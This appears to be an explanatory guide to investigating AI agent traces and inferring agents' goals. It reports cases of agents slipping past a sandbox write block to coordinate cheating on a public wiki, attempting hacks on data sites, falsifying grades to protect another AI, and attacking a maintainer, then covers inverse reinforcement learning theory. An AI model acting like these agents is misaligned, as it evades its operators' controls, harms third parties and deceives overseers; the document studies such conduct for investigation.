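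Suppose the sales agent needs an exchange rate and gets it from a public web archive instead of the bank's own site. This may be harmless even though it looks furtive. The company's firewall may block the bank's site, the site may reject automated visitors, or training may have taught the agent to try archives first because they usually work. More worryingly, the agent may be avoiding a channel its operator watches, or it may want to reach someone its operator wouldn't let it reach.

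The best clue is usually what happened just before the odd step. If the agent tried the bank and got an error, the archive was probably a substitute, and the agent can be expected to return to the bank once it can. If it never tried the bank, habit and concealment are both more likely. The investigator should also check whether the agent sent company data through the channel, such as customers' telephone numbers, or only asked for an exchange rate.

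### The agents on the German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, collusion.wiki, September 4, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSE wiki, a German-language programming site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents' environment let them read the internet but blocked them from writing to it. They found a way to post through requests that should only have fetched pages. Their first posts, on May 24, were lists of useful links. From June 16, the agents addressed one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results.

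In these posts, the agents had recorded their questions and time limits. One agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes before the next. The researchers concluded from the posts that each agent had to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five, on the web. This inference is fairly safe because the agents had to describe their tasks accurately to get any help. The posts did not show whether the task was part of training or of a test.

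The agents' posts were a better guide to their task than the channel they used, a public wiki. Their page names referred to matters such as construction wages, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability. That is a natural guess about agents that share ways around security restrictions.

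Several clues suggested that OpenAI operated the agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses (ictbusiness.biz, *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*). Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI had also viewed the wiki shortly before the agents became inactive.

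Each clue is weak by itself. An agent can choose any name, and these agents also impersonated the site's moderators. Anyone can rent computers from Azure, and OpenAI's staff might have been investigating somebody else's agents. Together, the clues made OpenAI the obvious candidate. After Reuters reported the story, the company confirmed that the agents were its own.

The agents' motive was harder to establish. The researchers' best guess is that the agents used one another's work to cheat on their tasks, which fits well with their requests for answers under time pressure. The researchers say the agents' chains of thought would probably provide much more evidence, but only OpenAI has those. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether an agent that posted an answer expected something in return or wanted to help. It is also unclear whether the agents understood the block on writing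 as a rule or as a technical nuisance.

At least one agent knew that a person objected to the posts. On June 19, it noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that the page would last longer. The agent was now working against someone who was trying to close its substitute channel too, so the need to replace a closed channel doesn't fully explain the backup. The backup still served the same aim of keeping the answers available, so an investigator can learn more from it about what the agent would do to reach that aim than about the aim itself.

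OpenAI called the episode misalignment, which rules out the operator having asked for it. But the label could apply either to an agent that wanted to finish its assigned task or to one that had learned to value a passing grade for its own sake.

### Public web services as a way around closed doors

Less than a week after the wiki report, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Later that month, the nonprofit research group Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which identified about 30,000 requests that may have come from agents. Urlquery.net scans web addresses for security threats, and the agents apparently used it to fetch pages they couldn't otherwise get.

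In a case from March 6, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly. When that failed, it tried a service that turns web pages into plain text, and when that failed too, it resorted to a more elaborate workaround. The order matters because an agent that wanted above all to avoid notice would have had little reason to start with the most open approach.

In May and June 2026, after ordinary retrieval had failed, agents made crude attempts to hack three public data providers: a university library in New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health institute. None of their tasks appears to have involved cybersecurity. The failed requests explain why the agents looked for another way to get the data, but they don't fully explain the hacking attempts, since most software doesn't attack a server after receiving an error message.

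Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched, but they did not link the attempt on the library. They consider similar traffic from November 2025 weaker evidence because it was less sophisticated and may have come from other agents. They found no sign that any of the three attacks succeeded, although the service also allows private scans, which they couldn't see. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

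Outsiders can sometimes identify the exact question an agent was trying to answer. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through a Portuguese web archive on June 17. The requests included codes for the 2017–18 school year, victims of race-based bullying, and South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia. A question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google, covers the same year, kind of bullying and states. A match this specific is unlikely to be a coincidence.

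The match is better evidence of what the task was than of who ran it, because anyone can run a public benchmark. To identify the operator, the researchers point to a tag beginning with "oai" in more than 10,000 of the requests. They add that 99.6% of tagged requests specified some combination of year, measure and state. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since anyone looking up state figures on that site would probably specify the same things. The tagged request they give as an example specifies a different year, measure and state, which would fit an agent still working out what the codes meant.

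In the 40 seconds before one attempted hack, an agent entered a series of strange values where the site expected a state code. It might have been learning how the site handled ordinary input or already looking for a weakness. Cable and colleagues say the purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning. They also found 899 requests to Canada's national archive about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of which carried attacks. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

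That caution was sensible, because other companies' models do similar things. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past checks on websites during benchmark runs, and two other cases in which both the model and the operator are unknown. If an agent uses an unusual channel that OpenAI's agents have used before, that is therefore only moderate evidence that the agent is OpenAI's.

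### What regular timing can show

Suppose the sales agent opens the customer contacts at 3 a.m., six hours after the rest of its work. It may have been waiting for another program to unlock the table, or the company's scheduler may have restarted an interrupted job. Somebody may have just sent it a new request, or it may have waited until nobody was watching. Investigators can check the first two explanations against the database and scheduler logs, and the third against the record of incoming messages. To support the last, they need evidence that the agent knew when people were watching, and preferably a pattern of acting when they weren't.

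Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, attracted worldwide attention by appearing to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. Their human owners could also tell them what to post, so it was unclear whose ideas these were. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used how regularly each account posted to try to distinguish what agents posted on their own from what their owners told them to post.

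The method relies on a feature of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. It wakes an agent on a schedule, at intervals of at least four hours on Moltbook. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes back to sleep. A person can prompt it at any moment, which should make its posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

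Suppose an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63 hours, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.16. Gaps of 1, 0.5, 12, 0.5 and 6 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.13. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as somewhere in between. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

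These thresholds can misclassify agents that nobody prompts. If an agent wakes every four hours but posts at only a random fraction p of those times, its coefficient is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes, so an agent that posts less often ends up in the middle group. Interruptions have a larger effect. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.4, well into the human range. Moltbook went offline during the study, for 44 hours according to Li, so a fair calculation has to exclude that gap.

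Li could not check the method directly, because no accounts were known to be autonomous or prompted. The content of the posts and the owners' profiles showed no significant association with timing, so Li relied mainly on the shutdown as a check. Moltbook had reset every agent's login by the time it came back, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the agents with active human operators returned first, as the method would predict.

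But the same paper reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains this by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and resumed before people did. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other. If every agent did need a person to reconnect it, an agent's quick return shows only that its owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent write its own posts.

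The paper's best-known finding, that none of six viral trends began with a clearly autonomous account, is weaker than it sounds. Li couldn't use timing to classify the first posters of two of the trends. The autonomous group is also so small that if the other four trends had begun with accounts chosen at random, there would still be about a 51% chance that none of those accounts was in it.

Li also found that all six trends faded after the restart. Anti-human posts fell most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, possibly because they depended on people who didn't come back. However, posts about "my human" also fell by almost three quarters, and Li attributes those posts to topics that Moltbook suggested to its agents. A trend can evidently fade without having depended on human prompting, and some of these may have faded because they were no longer new.

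Regular timing can even be a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the early data, and when more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one person ran them all with a script. The regularity shows only that a program set the timing, but a person may still have decided what the accounts were for. Irregular timing is ambiguous too. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that Moltbook shares many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, so a humanlike rhythm may not require a human behind each post.

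### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An agent can act without a prompt and still be following its operator's lead, as a case from February 2026 shows. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, which then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh wrote on his own blog that the agent had been active day and night around that time, which he took as evidence that no person was directing each step.

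The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had neither told it to write the attack nor read the post before it appeared. They also disclosed the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to have strong opinions and not to back down. If this account is true, a timing analysis would correctly show that nobody prompted the post, but it would not reveal these standing instructions, which make a public quarrel over a rejected contribution much less surprising. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, so the agent's full record would be needed to confirm their account.

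The agent's aim remains uncertain even with the file. It may have been acting out the combative character its operator gave it, or it may have wanted its code accepted and used the post to apply pressure. If it was acting out the character, the behaviour came mainly from the operator's instructions, whereas wanting its code accepted could involve a goal it had picked up in training.

### Fingerprints identify the agent, not its reasons

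Investigators can also identify an agent by its habits. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded how visitors connected to it, when they made requests and how they moved the mouse, typed and scrolled. They used these records to distinguish six web agents from one another, from people and from conventional web crawlers, with 100% accuracy in their own test. Three of the agents ran on the same language model, so these habits evidently depend on the software around the model. The classifier was much less reliable when it had only three requests to work from, scoring just above 60% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications.

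*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instead identifies the agent's underlying model. An auditor asks the agent to copy awkward strings of characters into a tool call. Models tend to make different errors and repair them in different ways. With 50 strings, the method picked the right one of six models 96.0% of the time, even when the agent claimed to be another model. With one string, its accuracy was 65.2%. The repairs were essential for distinguishing a small and a large model from the same family, because their first errors were too similar.

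This method requires access to a working agent and a list of candidate models, so it can't identify an agent from an old log alone. Neither kind of fingerprint helps identify an agent's motive. The sales agent would have the same fingerprint whether it opened the contacts for its operator, for the author of a planted instruction or for itself.

### Five reasons an agent might stop

An abrupt stop is easy to overinterpret, because the agent may have had no part in it. The main possibilities leave somewhat different evidence.

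| Reason for stopping | How the trace tends to end | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The budget ran out | With a hurried answer, handover notes or unfinished work | How much computing or time the agent had left |
| Something outside ended the run | In the middle of an action, often at the same moment as other agents | Logs from the system that runs the agents |
| The agent refused | With an objection, or with no further work on the request | The request or discovery just before the stop |
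| It believed the task was done | With a final answer or report | What the agent knew about the result |
| It sacrificed its run | With an act it expected to end or spoil the run | Requests from others, and who gained from the act |

Open refusals are the easiest to recognise. In experiments described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown, calling them unethical. Gemini 3 Pro kept working but protected the other AI by inventing technical reasons to mark its wrong answers as correct. An investigator who looks only for unfinished tasks would miss this second kind of resistance.

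A final answer usually suggests that the agent thought it had finished, but some of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack submitted answers to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so that agent could not see the result itself. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that would detect the scorer and report to the others on the message board.

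Wijk and colleagues report that coordinators then recruited volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left. Peers urged one agent to keep its promise to submit a deliberately wrong answer, arguing that the information could save hundreds of others. It hesitated over giving up its remaining budget but seems to have agreed. Another agent, with a very large budget left, also had doubts but finally wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

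The choice of volunteers makes their stops hard to interpret, because an agent near the end of its budget would soon have stopped anyway. Its actions alone may look like an ordinary last attempt. The agent with plenty of budget left is a clearer case, and the messages asking for volunteers are even better evidence.

These sacrifices were also smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag. The agent that had proposed the scripts removed its own a few minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high. That suggests it still cared about its score and would help its peers only at an acceptable risk.

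Some agents risked ending their runs without meaning to end them. One volunteered to try to force a reset of its computing environment. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. In another case, seven agents stopped within five minutes while volunteers were testing a way to falsify tool outputs. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. The investigators didn't confirm that the test caused these stops. If it did, the agents had accepted a danger without wanting the result. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, crashing during a test was a side effect, whereas submitting to trigger the scorer was a means to the agents' end.

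### The stops of July 12 and June 22

Many agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and the Hugging Face attack faded afterward. By early that morning, all eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents that stopped together.

Their reasoning is sound but limited. Many of the agents that stopped came from two batches that had started at different times, so they were unlikely to exhaust their budgets at the same moment. The agents also discussed their budgets often, yet the investigators saw no mention of a deadline that many of them shared. However, the investigators don't know what stopped the agents, and they didn't examine the ends of the transcripts, which might have shown whether the agents were in the middle of something.

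Even that check could mislead, because some transcripts end before the agent's activity does. Among 100 randomly chosen messages, the investigators found three that appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after their probable author's transcript ended. The latest came from a script running in the background, so the agent itself may have already stopped. An investigator should compare the last entry in a transcript with outside records before treating it as the agent's last act.

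If something did kill the agents, the end of their activity isn't evidence that they had lost interest in Hugging Face or found what they wanted. Killing them would also have removed some of the best evidence about their aims. They probably had no chance to choose and submit a final way of cheating, so nobody knows what most of them would have done with the information they were looking for.

When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, one of them received an error, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. In a list of actions, this would look much like giving up, but the agent's reasoning shows that it was ready to continue and had misunderstood why it was blocked.

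The wiki agents' sudden stop is harder to explain, because outsiders had none of their transcripts. The agents stopped editing on June 22, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI had first appeared the day before. The collusion.wiki researchers think OpenAI probably intervened, and Willison presumes the company shut the agents down.

It is unlikely that the agents gave up because the wiki's administrator kept deleting their pages. Cable and colleagues found that similar traffic on urlquery.net, which the administrator did not control, collapsed on the same day. The agents' tasks might have ended on schedule, or OpenAI might have blocked their routes to the internet and left them running, and either would explain why both sites went quiet. A short burst of edits on a different topic on July 1 and 2 suggests that some agents could still reach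 the wiki, which counts against a lasting block.

Visits from OpenAI peaked on June 26, when 33 linked addresses accounted for 30% of all the activity that the researchers attribute to people at the company. Those visits came four days too late to have caused the silence, though they would be consistent with staff examining what had happened. The case for a shutdown therefore depends mainly on the first visits, on June 21. OpenAI could settle the question from its own logs, but Nolan reports that the company did not say in its public statement when it had learned about the wiki.

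## Why behaviour alone does not determine the goal

OpenAI's logs could show why the wiki agents stopped, but they might not show what the agents wanted. Even if we knew exactly what an agent would do in every possible situation, many different goals could explain its behaviour. Several mathematical results make this precise, and each exposes an assumption that an investigator has to get from somewhere other than the trace.

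### Many rewards for one behaviour

The results come from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its actions. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Inverse planning usually picks from a short list of goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with every possible reward function.

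Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one available. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem: a policy π is optimal for rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy, and P_a holds them for an agent that takes action a instead. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards. The condition means that the agent can't do better by switching to action a for one step.

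If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and any policy meets the condition, because no choice is worse than another. Nobody would explain a real trace this way, but the condition also allows plausible alternatives and mixtures of them. If a trace is optimal both for writing a summary and for collecting contacts, it is optimal for every blend of the two, because the sum of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.

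Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes only the units.

Allowing for noise removes the zero reward, since an agent with nothing to gain would act at random. It doesn't remove the rest. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent whose choices follow a rule much like the softmax rule of inverse planning. They prove that the rewards behind its policy can be anything of the form

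R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next, and v(s) is what the agent expects to gain from situation s onwards. Behaviour fixes the first term, but v can be any function at all. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so 10 remain free.

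An observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether an action brings a reward now or the prospect of one later. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. One agent gets 9 points for opening the customer contacts and nothing for its next step. Another gets nothing for opening them and 10 points for its next step, whatever that is. Those 10 points are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the moment of opening the contacts, so the two agents always make the same choices.

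### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who lacks this knowledge. They treat behaviour as a planner p applied to a reward function R, where p contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

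Suppose an agent can open the contacts or leave them alone, and it opens them. Any of these agents would do so:

| Agent | Reward for opening | Reward for leaving | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always opens, whatever the rewards |

The anti-rational agent wants the opposite of what the rational agent wants but reliably does what it wants least, so the two behave identically. Any planner p has a counterpart like this. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. This holds in every situation, so watching the agent for longer, or elsewhere, doesn't help. The indifferent agent's behaviour is even less informative, because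 a planner that ignores rewards is compatible with every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these hypotheses, absurdly complicated as they seem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's behaviour is 10,000 characters long. A planner and a reward that together generate this behaviour can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward would then be a shorter program for the behaviour. But "do exactly this, and want nothing" takes only a few characters more than 10,000, so it is among the simplest explanations available. The anti-rational explanation is only about two minus signs longer than the rational one, so simplicity can't separate those either.

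The true explanation is probably longer than the one that treats the agent as indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. For a human, the true explanation would have to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that the lengths depend on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. That would be cheating, because choosing the language would require already knowing the answer.

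Baker and colleagues' rule of giving elaborate goals lower priors works only because they had already fixed the planner. If the planner must also be inferred, a lower prior for complexity can favour the wrong combination of planner and goal.

Unusual beliefs can hide an agent's goal even if the agent is rational. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. If she wants money and goes by the odds, she calls. She also calls if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence makes her think he will. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, and an observer can't tell which one she has from the call alone, though knowing how she decided could settle it.

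An investigator can safely dismiss the anti-rational agent. An assistant that has completed thousands of tasks would have to have wanted to fail at all of them and never managed to. A milder version is much harder to dismiss. Suppose the sales agent makes its three-step detour to the contacts in 15% of ordinary runs. By Ramírez and Geffner's formula, a clumsy agent with β = 0.58 and no interest in the contacts would detour at this rate. So would a more careful agent, with β = 1, that values the contacts at about 1.3 steps' worth of effort. An investigator therefore can't tell from the detour rate alone whether the agent is a bad planner with the operator's goal or a better planner with a slightly different goal.

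### Small errors in the assumed planner

An investigator has to assume some planner, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct planner does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct goal. They score the error from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated rewards score about 0.5. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no method that relies on it can guarantee an error below 0.5.

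Suppose the agent with 9 points now and the agent with 10 points later would each get 8.5 for leaving the contacts alone. At γ = 0.9, both agents open them. If the true discount factor is 0.8, the first agent still gets 9 from opening them, but the second values opening them at only 8 and leaves them alone. An investigator who assumes 0.9 therefore treats the two rewards as interchangeable, although they lead to opposite choices at 0.8. A much smaller error can cause the same problem. If the rewards are 90 now or 100 later and leaving the contacts alone is worth 89.5, both agents open them at 0.9, but at 0.89 the second values opening them at only 89 and leaves them alone.

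Errors about what actions do are just as serious. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid whose floor may be slippery. On a firm floor, an agent that steps right goes right. On a slippery one, it goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for any rightward movement. Another subtracts 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 for either rightward diagonal. Both reverse the signs for leftward movement. On the slippery floor, stepping right earns 1 point on average under both functions, so the agent behaves identically. On the firm floor, the first function rewards it for going right and the second rewards it for going left.

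This second kind of error is more worrying for agent traces. It's unclear whether a language-model agent has a discount factor in any useful sense, but it certainly has expectations about what its actions will achieve. Anyone who assumed that the agents attacking Hugging Face expected the real scorer would have got the floor wrong.

A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Their theorem concerns an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and lets the size of the rewards vary. The sales calculation used one trace and fixed the penalty for every step at 1, so the rewards could not be rescaled to offset a change in β. Changing β therefore moved the probability that the sales agent was collecting contacts from 3.9% to 80%.

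These are worst-case theorems, so a single pair of confusable rewards is enough to break the guarantee, even if most pairs cause no trouble. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates might exclude the troublesome pairs. An investigator comparing five plausible goals may never meet such a pair, but would get no warning if they did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of the agent still yields a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's own.

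### Steps that serve many goals

Some steps are weak evidence of an agent's goal, even when the investigator correctly understands how the agent plans. An agent trying to leak customer contacts needs access to the contacts table, and so does one trying to correct a misspelt name in it. Since both goals require that step, it can't be used to tell them apart. It also can't be used to tell whether the agent is pursuing its own goal or following a planted instruction that calls for the same actions.

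Agents with different goals very often take the same steps, because access, credentials and information are useful for so many purposes. This ambiguity is awkward because these steps also tend to alarm people. Hugging Face credentials were equally useful to an agent looking for the scorer's code and to one looking for a solution to copy, so taking them was good evidence that an agent was willing to break in but weak evidence of its reason. Later actions are more useful for identifying the goal, once different goals require different steps.

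A step can also be both a means and an end. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest path to square x, and some of those paths pass through square y. The agent may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from y and visit y whenever doing so adds no steps. Its behaviour in that grid is the same either way. Rearranging the walls can show that y is rewarding in itself, and roughly how rewarding, if the agent settles for y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

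An agent that knows someone is watching may choose a path that fits several goals, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour alone may then not be enough to identify its goal.

Robots can be designed to move in ways that reveal their goals. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal. The two can conflict. If a robot arm is reaching for the left of two neighbouring cups, the predictable movement is nearly straight. Swinging out to the left first is less efficient but shows sooner which cup the arm is reaching for. But Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that people became less confident about the robot's intent when its motion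 strayed too far from what they expected.

Efficiency is harder to use as evidence of an agent's goal when the agent takes extra steps to make its behaviour legible. A software agent that records a reason before each database query would score lower under a method that only counts steps, even if its developers trained it to do this so that the operator could follow its work.

### Testing the assumed planner

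Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out inferring everything from behaviour with no assumptions about the planner, but some assumptions may still be better than others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models of rationality, so those models can be tested and found wrong. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from data and reported significant practical difficulties.

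To test the sales agent, the investigator could count how often it makes equally long detours to tables that should interest no one, such as a list of discontinued box sizes. The clumsy agent would make a given detour of this kind in 15% of runs, while the careful agent that wants contacts would make it in only 4.7%. Over 200 runs, that is about 30 detours against 9, a difference that is easy to see.

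The comparison works only if the agent has no interest in box sizes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a formal counterpart, due to van der Laan and colleagues, in which the observer can identify the reward exactly if a known way of behaving has zero expected reward in every situation. The observer has to know this already. Armstrong and Mindermann would rightly call it a normative assumption, one the observer can't infer from behaviour. But it is far weaker than the conclusion it supports, and it seems reasonable for an investigator to make it.

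### Observing the agent in several environments

Goals that lead to the same action in one situation often lead to different actions in another. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with complete freedom to design the agent's surroundings could learn its whole reward function, apart from the units. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations, many pairs at once, and keeps the winners. With 100 situations, about seven rounds find the one it likes best, and another seven find the one it likes least. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty, so seven more rounds place every reward within 1% of the full range, for a total of about 21 experiments.

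Nobody has that much control over a company's computer systems. In a more realistic trial, Amin and Singh could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze, in which one square was worth 10 points and five others were worth 1. When they observed the agent in a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

Cao and colleagues need far fewer environments. Two are enough if the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in them, or in some cases if only the discount factor differs. Either exactly one reward function fits the behaviour in both, up to an added constant, or none does. If none fits, some assumption is false, but the result doesn't show which one. The agent may not be noisy in the assumed way, or its goal may have changed between the two environments.

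A change of goal between environments is a serious possibility for language-model agents, because their goals can depend on the text they are given. Changing an agent's surroundings often means changing that text, so the investigator may be comparing two goals when the mathematics requires the goal to stay the same. Environments that are too similar cause a different problem, because small errors in estimating the agent's policy can become large errors in the reward inferred from it.

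Observing an agent in several environments is still the best way to distinguish goals that share intermediate steps, or any goals that would produce different behaviour under conditions the investigator can create. With an AI agent, the investigator can do this by rerunning it in altered conditions. Reruns can't rule out an anti-rational agent, which behaves the same as its rational counterpart in every environment, or a zero reward if the agent isn't assumed to be noisy. The investigator has to exclude those on other grounds.

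### Using knowledge of the agent's training

An agent's training is one source of such grounds. Developers reward agents for succeeding at tasks, so training is very unlikely to produce a planner that seeks out failure. Training records can also raise the prior probability of particular goals. For example, OpenAI found that rewarded cheating became more common during training, which makes a learned desire for passing grades more plausible. In Skalse and Abate's terms, such knowledge shrinks the set of candidate rewards, which can exclude the pairs that cause the worst errors.

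Knowing what an agent was rewarded for doesn't usually narrow its possible goals to one. The CoinRun agent's designers knew they had rewarded reaching the coin, but the agent learned to go right. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level. The training reward is therefore consistent with every goal that would have scored well in training, including ones nobody had in mind.

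Even knowing an agent's goal would not always be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an agent that makes the choices it believes are best and has learned exactly what its actions do in its training environment. They consider this reasonable for an agent trained there by reinforcement learning. In their example, a medical AI knows that treatment A succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, which never happened in training. The AI might believe that A will now succeed for 80% and B for 20%, or that A will succeed for 40% and B for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular actions in a new setting, but in this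 example it rules out neither treatment.

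## Rerunning the agent with changed instructions

An investigator who still has access to the agent can rerun it with one thing changed and see whether the odd behaviour changes too.

### Setting up the comparison

The investigator first restores the conditions in which the agent acted, using the same model version, instructions and tools, any notes the agent had saved from earlier tasks, and copies of the files and databases as they stood before the run. Working on copies also keeps a misbehaving agent away from the real contacts.

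Next, the investigator runs the unchanged task many times, because a language model's output is partly random and the same agent may open the table in one run and ignore it in the next. The investigator then runs the changed version the same number of times and compares how often the agent makes the detour in each. A small number of runs can be misleading. If the agent makes the detour in 15% of ordinary runs, ten changed runs would all lack it by chance about one time in five, even if the change had no effect.

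Each of the main changes tests a different explanation.

| Change | Version for the sales agent | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | State that the summary needs only totals by product | If the agent misread the task, the detour should become rare |
| Remove the operator's goal | Ask for a stock count, with no standing instructions | If the agent has its own goal, the detour should continue |
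| Remove suspect text | Replace the supplier's page with a harmless one | If the page carried a planted instruction, the detour should stop |
| Remove the benefit | Leave a copy of the contacts in the agent's working folder | If the agent wanted the contacts themselves, it should no longer open the table |

Clarifying an instruction is easily confused with forbidding the behaviour. "The summary needs only totals by product" corrects a misunderstanding, while "Do not open the contacts" would stop any reasonably obedient agent, even one that wanted the contacts but cared more about following orders. If the detour disappears after a prohibition, the investigator learns that the agent obeys prohibitions but very little about why it made the detour.

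### Why models resisted being shut down

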